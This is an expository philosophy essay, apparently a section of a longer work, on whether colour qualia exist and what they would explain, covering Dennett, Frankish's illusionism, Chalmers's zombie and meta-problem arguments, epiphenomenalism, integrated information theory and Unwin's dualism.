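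Neuroscientists might be able to find out which operation took place, but they would have more trouble if the person later adapted and said that grass looked normal again. Even if they traced the recovery to the memory connections, grass might still look red to the person, whose memories have changed to match. Or memory might affect the signals before the colour experience arises, in which case grass looks green again. The person's reports fit both possibilities, so the scientists could decide between them only if they knew at which stage the experience occurs. De León finds it odd to think that memory comes first. He asks what a juggler who remembers 28 balls of different colours would see on picking one up, if the juggler's brain had to compare it with his memories before he saw it.

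### Two coffee tasters

Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn have each spent about six years tasting coffee for Maxwell House to make sure its flavour never changes. Both used to love it but no longer do. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him but his standards have risen. Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different to him, so something must have gone wrong with his taste buds or his brain. Dennett asks how either man could know. The taste may have drifted too slowly for Chase to notice, and Sanborn may misremember how good the coffee was, much as adults misremember the size of a childhood desk.

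Tests could help. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee that he tasted a few minutes ago, nobody should trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. But then Chase knows his qualia only in the way he knows the temperature of a room. He can judge it roughly, and a thermometer can correct him. Some defenders of qualia accept this. *Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997) describes belief in qualia as simply the view that perception normally produces personal, subjective sensory qualities. These might be physical, and people might be wrong about them. This view is reasonable, but it gives up much of the thick sense of qualia.

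The coffee case also gives a reason to doubt that qualia are intrinsic. When Chase says that he dislikes a taste that has not changed, his wife answers that disliking it changes the experience. If she is right, the taste depends partly on his reactions, so it is not intrinsic. If she is wrong, Chase has to separate the taste from all his reactions to it, which he has no way to do. The same problem arises for colour in the dispute over cool red, where Levine and Hardin could not agree whether warmth is part of how red looks.

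A believer in qualia can say that there is still a fact about how the coffee tastes to Chase, even if he cannot discover it. Dennett answers with the example of goggles that turn the visual world upside down. People who wear them adapt within days, which raises the question of whether their visual field turned the right way up again or the rest of their mind adjusted to an upside-down one. He thinks that only a naive view of vision requires an answer, and he sees no reason to treat colours differently. But up and down are plausibly just relations between what people see and how they move and react, and it is disputed whether the look of red is also a matter of relations.

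### Why experiences are hard to describe

Dennett accepts that people have trouble describing their experiences, and explains why by comparison with an old spy trick. Two agents who have never met each carry half of a torn Jell-O box. The torn edge is so intricate that no practical description would let anyone make a matching piece, so the easiest way to specify its shape is to hold up the other half. He thinks someone who sees red is in a similar position. Their brain detects a complicated property of surfaces, and they can specify it only as the property they detect in this way. On this account, experiences are impossible to describe in practice but not in principle, and they are private only because each person's detectors differ a little.

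Dennett also argues that an experience can seem simple without being simple. The sound of a guitar's open lowest string may seem to have no parts. If you then touch the string lightly at the octave fret while plucking it, you hear a purer note an octave higher. When you pluck the open string again, you can hear that higher note inside the original sound. The example shows that people can be wrong about whether an experience is simple, but it does not show that the experience of red has parts, because Dennett gives no such exercise for red.

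Dennett's last cases involve people with brain damage. One patient saw everything to the left of centre in shades of grey. Another could match and sort colours without error but could not name the ones he saw, and did not realise that anything was wrong. Nobody had checked whether the first patient could still sort colours on his grey side. If he could, Dennett thinks, the everyday idea of qualia would not tell us whether he had lost his colour experience there or only his ability to report it. De León replies that people form the idea in normal circumstances, and that nobody expects people in a department store to behave as usual when it is on fire. This is a good defence of the everyday idea, but researchers who study such patients still have to decide whether to trust what the patients report or how they sort colours.

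### The comparison with the life force

Scientists could use "qualia" for whatever brain states let people tell colours apart, but Dennett would rather say that there are no qualia. Biologists could likewise have kept *élan vital*, the old term for the life force, as a name for DNA. He thinks this would have been misleading, because DNA is nothing like what believers in the force had in mind. He wants anyone who uses the word "qualia" to show first that they are not making a mistake.

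The comparison with the life force works well against qualia in the thick sense. Saying that a tomato looks red because of an intrinsic, private property explains about as much as saying that a plant grows because of its life force. But biologists who gave up the life force still had to explain growth and reproduction, and Chalmers objected that experience likewise still has to be explained. Illusionists answer that what needs explaining is why experiences *seem* to have such qualities.

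### Frankish's illusionism

*Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish, 2025) is the most recent statement of this view to use colour as its main example. Most people think they can be wrong about whether a dress is yellow, but not about whether it seems yellow. Frankish argues that they know less about their own experience than they suppose. People assume they see colours clearly out to the edge of their vision, but someone staring straight ahead will struggle to name the colour of an object held at that edge.

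People also often miss large changes, such as a car in a picture turning from red to green during a flicker of the screen. Frankish asks what happens to the viewer's red quale. If it turns green at once, the viewer is wrong about their own qualia. If it stays red until the viewer notices the change, it cannot be what enables them to notice. Someone who believes in qualia only in the thin sense can accept that the experience changed and the viewer missed it. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks people cannot be wrong about their qualia.

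Frankish's alternative borrows Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain". Information about a stimulus becomes famous when it affects many systems at once, including attention, memory, emotion and speech. On this view, seeing yellow is the whole pattern of reactions that yellow things normally cause, not a further experience that those reactions produce. Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism* presents him as explaining consciousness rather than denying it. Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* objects that similar neural activity in the spinal cord and cerebellum occurs without consciousness. Frankish could answer that activity there does not become famous. Critics will still ask why fame should amount to seeing yellow, and Frankish has to explain why that question seems so pressing.

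### Why red would seem simple

Chalmers thinks that everyone should want that explanation. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, calls the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem the meta-problem. What people say is behaviour, so he counts this among the easy problems. He also requires the explanation not to mention consciousness. His suggestions and those of Frankish and Dennett combine into an account of red with five steps:

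1. The visual system compares the responses of the L, M and S cones and uses the results to sort surfaces.
2. The parts of the brain that handle speech and reasoning receive a result, such as "red", but not the cone responses or the comparisons behind it.
3. To keep track of which surfaces are alike, the brain represents them as sharing a simple quality.
4. The brain also keeps track of its own states, and represents seeing red in a similarly simplified way.
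5. The person cannot divide red into parts, so they call it simple. They can compare it with other colours but cannot describe it alone, so they call it indescribable. They have no further reason to give for thinking that they are seeing red, so they take themselves to know it directly.

Research on the retina and cortex supports step 1. The evidence for step 2 is also strong. Nobody can tell by introspection how strongly their L cones are responding, and Andy Rider did not notice his red-green deficiency until he was an adult. Steps 3 and 4 are conjectures. They describe a sensible way to design a brain, but neither Chalmers nor Frankish offers recordings of a brain working this way. Dennett describes his explanation of why qualia seem simple as a hypothesis, and Frankish admitted in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that illusionists could so far offer only "vague sketches". People do describe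 red as step 5 predicts, but this is weak support, because philosophers devised the account to fit those descriptions.

A computer program illustrates how step 5 might follow from step 2. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a program by Buck Shlegeris that stores each colour as a number from 0 to 255. The part that works out answers to questions can access only the sizes of the differences between these numbers. The table gives an invented example and a second program whose numbers run the other way.

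| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 20 | 30 | 140 | 10 | 120 | 110 |
| Second program | 235 | 225 | 115 | 10 | 120 | 110 |

Shlegeris's program can work out that colour 1 is more like colour 2 than colour 3. If someone asks whether colour 1 has the value 20, it outputs "I don't know", although the colour's number is in its memory. It also concludes that another program's colours could be inverted relative to its own. A system can therefore form the idea of an inverted spectrum because its reasoning lacks certain information, whether or not it experiences anything.

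The program leaves much of the account untested. Shlegeris wrote its starting assumptions, and its conclusion that nobody can be mistaken about their own experiences comes from a separate rule, based on a theory by the philosopher François Kammerer, rather than from the missing information. Muehlhauser does not think the program is a convincing answer to people who find illusionism short on detail, and he and Shlegeris decided not to continue the work. It is easier to write a program that only produces the right words. A short one on the website Reducing Suffering takes a wavelength of 662 and outputs a statement that it sees red, adding that why this feels like something "seems completely unexplained".

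Chalmers stresses that missing information alone does not explain the puzzlement. Most people do not know how their computer works, but they do not conclude that it is non-physical. They also know that they believe Paris is in France without knowing how their brain stores the belief, and few find this as mysterious as the look of red. Step 3 might explain the difference if the brain represents colours, but not beliefs, as simple qualities.

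People accept fairly easily that tomatoes lack the simple redness they seem to have, but find it much harder to accept that their experiences lack it too. This difference still needs explaining. In an interview quoted in *Are Feels Real?*, Frankish suggests that children first think of blue as belonging to the sky. Later they notice that they can experience colours without the usual causes, as in dreams, and move the quality into the mind. This may explain some of the resistance, since people have nowhere left to put the quality if it isn't in the mind either, but it too is a conjecture. Susan Blackmore, who is sympathetic to illusionism, does not think any version of it has entirely done away with the hard problem.

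### Is a seeming itself an experience?

After you stare at a purplish blue patch, a white wall may look yellow. The wall's yellow colour is an illusion, but you still have an experience of yellow. Many critics think illusionism defeats itself for this reason. If qualia are an illusion, they say, the illusion must itself be an experience with qualia.

Frankish replies that this assumes the account of illusions he rejects. On his view, the yellow afterimage is a pattern of reactions. The visual system responds as it would to a yellow wall, even in someone who knows the wall is white. He takes the illusion of having qualia to be another pattern of reactions, including a firm belief that one has them. Chalmers rejects illusionism but agrees that it is coherent. People wrongly believe that they have detailed visual experience across their whole field of view, and we can explain the mistake without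 supposing that they also have a fully detailed experience.

This answers the charge of incoherence. But people who overestimate how much detail they see still see something, and it is harder to believe that someone could be wrong in thinking that a tomato looks some way to them. Frankish asks doubters to imagine all the effects that qualia would have, without the qualia. Doubters may be able to do this, but they will say they have imagined a zombie, a being that behaves like them but experiences nothing.

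### Does the thin sense survive?

None of Dennett's cases shows that coffee has no taste or that grass has no look. De León points out that Dennett introduces qualia as the ways things seem to us before he adds the four special properties. De León argues that this plainer idea survives Dennett's criticism. Schwitzgebel's definition by examples does not need the four properties either.

For Chalmers, this means that illusionists must make a much stronger claim to remove the hard problem. Weak illusionists say that consciousness exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have, such as being intrinsic or non-physical. He thinks some version of this view is almost certainly true, but weak illusionists still have to explain why there is anything it is like to see red. Only strong illusionists can dismiss that question, because they deny that there is anything it is like to see red.

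Dennett doubts that the thin sense is as uncontroversial as it looks. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker defined qualia as the "qualitative or phenomenal" features by which experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asks which features these are. Physical features of a brain state do not count, because people cannot introspect them. Dennett can introspect that some of his visual states tend to make him think about going to bed, but that tendency is not obviously a quale. He suspects that any attempt to say which features count will lead back to the thick sense. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, goes further and argues that four ways of understanding phenomenal consciousness as something real are all incoherent.

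*Phenomenal Consciousness*, an online exchange with Frankish, presents a less severe illusionist answer. People can still talk about what seeing red is like, as long as they are describing the colour's psychological impact on them.

Dennett's demand for a definition seems too strict for colour, because people can tell that crimson and turquoise look different without a theory of looks. His cases therefore don't refute the existence of qualia in the thin sense. But this difference in looks might still consist entirely in the different reactions the two colours cause.

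Chalmers also argues directly that strong illusionism is false, because it implies that nobody feels pain and people sometimes do. He could say the same about the look of a tomato. Frankish objects in *Not Disillusioned* that treating such experience as a given begs the question. Illusionists can add that their theory predicts that people will find it unbelievable. Chalmers accepts that his disbelief is therefore no evidence against them, but says that his evidence is the pain and not his conviction about it. Neither side can persuade the other this way, because an illusionist counts the pain only as a set of reactions. *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* argues that one must give up either physicalism or consciousness as people ordinarily conceive of it. That is true only if the ordinary conception rules out experience being physical, and the thin sense does not.

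### Does explaining a belief show that it is false?

If scientists confirmed all five steps, they could explain, without mentioning qualia, why people call red simple and indescribable. *Phenomenal Consciousness* compares illusionism with a psychological explanation of why people believe in ghosts. If fear, darkness and expectation fully explain the sightings, the sightings are no longer a reason to believe in ghosts. An illusionist can say the same about people's reports of qualia.

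Chalmers answers that an explanation can leave out the word for something without leaving out the thing. A physicist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing particles and light, without using the word "table". The belief would still be true, because those particles make up the table and help to cause the belief. Ghosts, however, play no part in the explanation of ghost sightings, however they are described. A physicalist can say that the look of red is more like the table than the ghosts, because it is one of the brain processes in the five steps. People would then be right that red looks some way to them, although they may be wrong that its look is simple or impossible to describe.

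Dualists have more trouble with this argument. If qualia are non-physical and have no effects, people would believe in them even if they didn't exist, so it is a coincidence that the belief is true. Chalmers is attracted to the view that consciousness carries out the processes that lead people to talk about it, somewhat as neurons carry out a computation, and so helps to cause the belief. He admits that it would still seem lucky that the belief is true, since something else might have carried out the same processes.

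Chalmers has also argued that people's direct acquaintance with their experiences justifies their beliefs about them, whatever caused those beliefs. The surgical case and the coffee tasters do not rule out that people are directly acquainted with how a colour looks to them now. But an illusionist would point out that, according to step 5, people will think they have this acquaintance whether or not they do.

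## What would qualia explain if they were added to the science?

Some dualists want science to treat experience as a basic feature of the world with its own laws, much as physicists treat electric charge. Physicists do not explain charge by anything more basic, but they use it to explain lightning, magnets and much else. It is much less clear what qualia would explain, since scientists can already describe, without mentioning qualia, a good deal of what happens between someone's looking at a tomato and calling it red.

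### Structure, function and zombies

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, puts the case for adding something in three steps:

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

Structure here means how things are arranged in space and time, and the mathematical form of physical states. Function means the causal role something plays in producing behaviour. Colour research fits the first premise, because scientists describe both cone-opponent signals and V4 responses by their similarities and differences. Chalmers does not expect new physics to be different, because relativity and quantum mechanics introduced only new structures and new laws for how they change.

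Structuralists about qualia will reject the second premise, since they think how colours look consists only of relations of likeness and difference. Chalmers replies that the likeness between red and orange holds between two particular looks, and that people can know about a matching pattern in the brain without knowing those looks. Blind people's knowledge of the colour circle gives this reply some support.

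A related argument uses zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. When it looks at a tomato, its cones and cortex respond as the person's would, and it says that the tomato looks red. The argument runs as follows:

1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If we can, zombies are possible, at least in a world with different laws.
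3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.

Chalmers does not think that zombies could exist under the actual laws of nature. The argument would work equally well with a duplicate to whom tomatoes looked green.

Functionalists such as Dennett deny the first step. They think that a being with all the right capacities would be conscious, and that zombies seem conceivable only until we think the case through carefully. Others expect zombies to become inconceivable as neuroscience advances, just as Hardin expected that we would no longer be able to conceive of red and green being exchanged.

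A third group of physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. People who knew no chemistry could conceive of water that was not H₂O, although no such thing is possible, and an experience of red might be identical with a brain state in the same way. Chalmers answers that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H₂O but not which brain state is an experience of red, so the physicalist would have to accept that identity without deriving it. He thinks connections of this kind are laws of nature, which hold between distinct things. The identity would be unusual, but Chalmers's own theory also needs connections that nobody can derive, so both sides have to accept something unexplained.

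In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll reverses the zombie argument. We can also conceive of a purely physical world in which people are conscious. If whatever we can conceive is possible, then physical facts can be enough for consciousness, and a physical duplicate of a conscious person that lacks consciousness is impossible. Carroll admits that neither argument will persuade many people on the other side. That seems right, because people who find zombies conceivable usually doubt physicalism already.

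### What makes someone say "red"?

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) uses a thought experiment to set out a physicalist objection to adding qualia. Suppose future neuroscientists measured the complete brain state of a person looking at a red rose, and used the laws of physics to predict that the person would soon remark on its beautiful redness. If the prediction requires only physical facts, qualia seem to have no role in explaining the remark.

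Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, sets out a fuller version. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, a principle that philosophers call causal closure. Conscious states have physical effects, as when someone calls a tomato red because of how it looks. Those effects do not have two separate sufficient causes. So conscious states must be physical. People who want to add qualia have to reject one of these premises or find another place for qualia among the causes:

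| View | Causes of the words "It looks red" | What a complete physiology would find |
|---|---|---|
| Qualia have no effects | A brain state causes the words and also causes the quale | No missing cause |
| Qualia act on the brain | A brain state causes the quale, which helps to cause the words | A change in the brain without a sufficient physical cause |
| Qualia are the inner nature of matter | A brain state causes the words, and the quale is what that state is like in itself | No missing cause |
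| Physicalism: the quale is a brain state | The brain state causes the words | No missing cause |

Only the second view predicts something that physiologists could look for and that physicalists do not expect.

### Looking for an effect on the brain

If qualia act on the brain, neurons somewhere between the cones and the muscles of speech should do something that their physical causes do not account for. Mørch reports that physiologists have found no sign of this in the processes they have examined. Researchers know a lot about cones and opponent cells, but much less about how activity in the cortex leads someone to say "red", so they could have missed an effect in the later steps.

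Carroll's argument relies on particle physics and does not require tracing neurons. Physicists have tested their theory of particles and forces at energies of up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical reactions in living things involve fewer than 100 and a photon of visible light carries two or three. They should already have detected any unknown field strong enough to affect a neuron. To add qualia, a theorist would have to change the laws of physics, for instance by making an electron's charge depend on whether it is in a conscious brain, and specify exactly how the laws change. Carroll concedes that particle experiments involve only a few particles at a time, so they do not strictly rule out special laws for complicated systems, but he sees no reason in physics to expect such laws.

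Quantum mechanics looks like a more promising place for qualia to act, because it gives only the probabilities of many events. Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, suggests that qualia influence which outcome occurs. On this proposal, when someone sees a colour, their neurons fire and produce an experience. The experience then steers the brain towards one of the outcomes that the laws allow, and the person writes about the colour. Brownstein accepts that the standard rule for calculating quantum probabilities would then have to change.

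The idea that experience changes the probability of events in neurons is testable in principle. Suppose the standard rule gives some event in a neuron a 50 per cent chance, and an experience of red raises the chance to 51 per cent. After 10,000 repetitions, the difference would be twice the standard error, which is about the smallest effect that researchers usually take seriously. But they would have to know which events to count and how large a change to expect, and nothing in colour science suggests either.

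Chalmers considers a different role for consciousness. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states until someone measures it, and conscious observation might make it settle into one. He admits that this might not give consciousness the kind of effect we expect. If the outcomes still follow the standard probabilities, the experience of a tomato's colour doesn't make anyone more likely to call it red.

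### Is it a coincidence that reports fit experiences?

A dualist can avoid any conflict with physics by denying that qualia have physical effects, a view called epiphenomenalism. T. H. Huxley, who held it, compared mental events to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which does nothing to drive the train. On this view, the red look of a tomato plays no part in making anyone say it looks red.

Even if words about a red look regularly follow it, the look may not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives the example of a falling barometer, which storms regularly follow although it does not cause them. One brain state could similarly cause both the red look and the words. Critics object that people could not then know about their own qualia, because they would say the same things without them. An epiphenomenalist can answer that, under the actual laws,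 the brain state that leads to the words always produces the quale too, so the words are a reliable sign of it.

It then seems a remarkable coincidence that the laws give people experiences that fit what they say. Brownstein argues that if qualia have no effects, they are arbitrary, because one could exchange red and green, or remove colours altogether, and people would still write about the blue of the ocean. Brownstein adds that zombies are very improbable, because a zombie's physical starting conditions would have to be "fine-tuned" for it to behave as if it had experiences. This second argument is weak. As illusionists propose, a brain that keeps track of its own colour processing could produce the same words for ordinary reasons, so the words themselves are not improbable.

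Pautz (2020) gives a more careful version in *Consciousness and Coincidence*. He imagines different laws connecting brains with experiences, under which everybody always has the same sensation, like that of floating in a lukewarm pool. Their brains would be the same as now, so they would still sort tomatoes from limes and say that red looks more like orange than like green. But their experience would give them no reason to say so. He also imagines people to whom oranges taste like rotten flesh, but who eat them eagerly and say they taste great. Pautz asks why the actual laws give people experiences that make sense of what they say and do.

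The problem depends on three assumptions: that experiences are distinct from brain states, that by their nature they give people reasons to believe and do things, and that causal closure is true. Dualists who think qualia act on the brain reject causal closure. Physicalists who identify experiences with brain states reject the first assumption, so they don't have to explain why two separate things agree. But Pautz points out that some physicalists still face the problem, because they hold that experiences necessarily depend on brain states but are distinct from them.

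The way children learn colour words removes part of the coincidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epiphenomenalists can say that a child hears "red" when red things are in view, so the word comes to stand for whatever sensation those things normally cause. If the laws gave everyone a green sensation when they saw tomatoes, "looks red" would stand for that sensation and people's reports would still be true. But this reply does not work for reports of similarity. In the lukewarm world, "looks red" and "looks green" stand for the same sensation, so people who say the two differ are wrong.

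An epiphenomenalist therefore has to explain why the relations between colour experiences match the relations that people report. A general law that gives similar experiences to similar brain states might explain the match, and would be less surprising than thousands of separate pairings that happened to fit. Chalmers mentions that the laws that produce the match might be the most natural ones, but accepts that an epiphenomenalist would have to show this. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue in *Psychophysical Harmony* that the match is evidence for God. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why the laws match the states of the universe so that anyone has experiences at all.

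### Qualia as the inner nature of matter

Bertrand Russell pointed out that physics describes things by their relations and effects. Mass, for example, is a tendency to resist acceleration, and physics does not describe what underlies this tendency. Perhaps it is the qualities of experience, or simpler qualities that combine to make them. Qualia would then have effects without breaking causal closure, because they would underlie the physical causes themselves. Chalmers finds this in some ways the most appealing of the views that keep qualia, though he says the appeal is largely aesthetic.

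Carroll objects that the extra qualities would still not help to explain behaviour. If each physical state always has the same quality, we can explain what a person does from the physical state alone. If the quality could vary while the physical state stayed the same, electrons in the same physical state could be happy or sad, and scattering experiments would have revealed the difference.

In *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), the philosopher Philip Goff replies that hardware does something even when other hardware could do the same job. The circuits in a laptop make Microsoft Word run, and Goff thinks consciousness underlies behaviour in the same way. Simpson likewise argues in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (2024) that matter could have mental aspects without any change to the known laws.

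Goff's reply is a good answer to the charge that qualia would do nothing. But Microsoft Word puts the same letters on the screen whichever chip runs it, so nobody can identify the chip from the letters. Likewise, a brain would produce the words "It looks red" even if its matter had a different inner nature, or one unsuited to experience.

The view also has trouble explaining a simple experience, such as seeing the even red of a tomato's skin. The brain state involved consists of a vast number of particles. If each has its own simple quality, nobody knows how these qualities could add up to one smooth expanse of red. Chalmers considers this the most serious problem for the view.

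### Integrated information theory and the structure of red

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory rejects the contrast between quality and structure. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) sums up the theory's central claim as "all quality is structure". Structure here means the pattern of causes and effects among the parts of a system, such as a group of neurons, rather than a colour's place among other colours, which is what structuralists about qualia mean by it. The theory identifies the quality of an experience with the shape of that pattern, so red would look as it does because of how certain neurons affect one another.

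The theory does not yet say what the pattern for red is. Its supporters begin by using introspection to divide an experience into parts. They have done this for visual space, in which people can notice that one region contains another, but red does not seem to have any parts. Hendren and colleagues suppose that closely connected groups of colour-selective neurons form patterns called colour kernels, and they admit that the term is a placeholder. They propose to look for the kernels indirectly:

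1. Find the groups of neurons that support colour experience.
2. Calculate the pattern of causes and effects for each hue, perhaps using a simplified model of the neurons.
3. Measure how closely the patterns for different hues match.
4. Compare the results with people's similarity ratings, such as those that Kawakita and colleagues collected.

If the theory is right, the pattern for red should be closer to the one for orange than to the one for blue. For now, researchers do not know enough about the neurons, and the calculation is very demanding.

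The proposal also lets researchers line up two of these patterns in several ways, for example by brightness instead of hue. Hendren and colleagues would look for the feature that reproduces the ratings, but a match is poor evidence for the theory if they chose the feature to produce it. They could instead choose the feature using some hues and then predict the ratings for others. The predictions would also have to be better than those from the neurons' firing rates alone, since most codes for hue would pass a weaker test.

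Even if the predictions succeeded, Mørch would ask why a system could not have a great deal of integrated information and no experience. Hendren and colleagues think the identity will seem less arbitrary because the theory starts from the properties of experience and works out what a physical system needs in order to have them. That may help researchers find the right pattern. But a zombie would have the same pattern, so anyone who found zombies conceivable before still would.

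### Unwin's dualism without a gap

Unwin defends dualism by denying that there is any special explanatory gap, whereas dualists usually argue from the gap. He thinks the absence of a gap is why nobody has to be a physicalist. Hering used facts about how colours look to support claims about physiology, and later scientists used physiology to explain how colours look. If both kinds of explanation make sense, how colours look is a legitimate subject for science whether or not it is physical. Unwin accepts that zombies are logically possible but holds that the laws of nature rule them out, along with pairs of people who have the same brain states but different colour experiences. His dualism therefore gives no new reason to doubt that other people see what we see.

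He suggests that these laws could work in both directions, so that a certain type of experience occurs if and only if a certain type of brain state does. Someone who called a tomato red would then not have done so without the experience of red, and every physical event could still have a physical cause. This makes the view easier to accept, but it does not make the experience a cause. Similarly, in normal conditions there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, but the barometer's fall does not cause the storm.

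Unwin's evidence is also weaker than it was, because he treats L−M as Hering's red-green process. Better physiology might fix this, but even then a physicalist could treat each of his laws as an identity and make the same predictions about which brain states go with which looks. Unwin gives good reason to think that dualism is compatible with colour science, but the science would work equally well without dualism.

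### Do qualia have to explain behaviour?

Physicalists sometimes argue that there is no reason to believe in qualia because nobody needs them to explain behaviour. Chalmers answers that this assumes behaviour is the only thing that needs explaining. If the look of a tomato is itself a fact to be explained, there can be reason to believe in it even if it does not help explain what people say.

This is a good answer to anyone who would leave out the look of the tomato. But adding a fact to the list of basic facts does not explain it. A dualist might propose a law that links a certain brain state to the look of red, but that link is what Levine wanted to understand. A physicalist can also accept that tomatoes look a certain way and say that this look is a brain state. The dualist then needs the argument from structure and function, or the zombie argument, to show that the physicalist is wrong.

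Carroll also doubts that people could know they had qualia if qualia made no physical difference. A zombie would sincerely say that it was experiencing the redness of red, and that it knew this from introspection. Carroll concludes that if the same brain processes produce these words with or without qualia, introspection is not a reliable guide to whether someone has qualia. Chalmers again counts the experience itself, which the zombie lacks, as his evidence. But he accepts that an outside observer of both might have no more reason to think Chalmers conscious than to think the zombie conscious.
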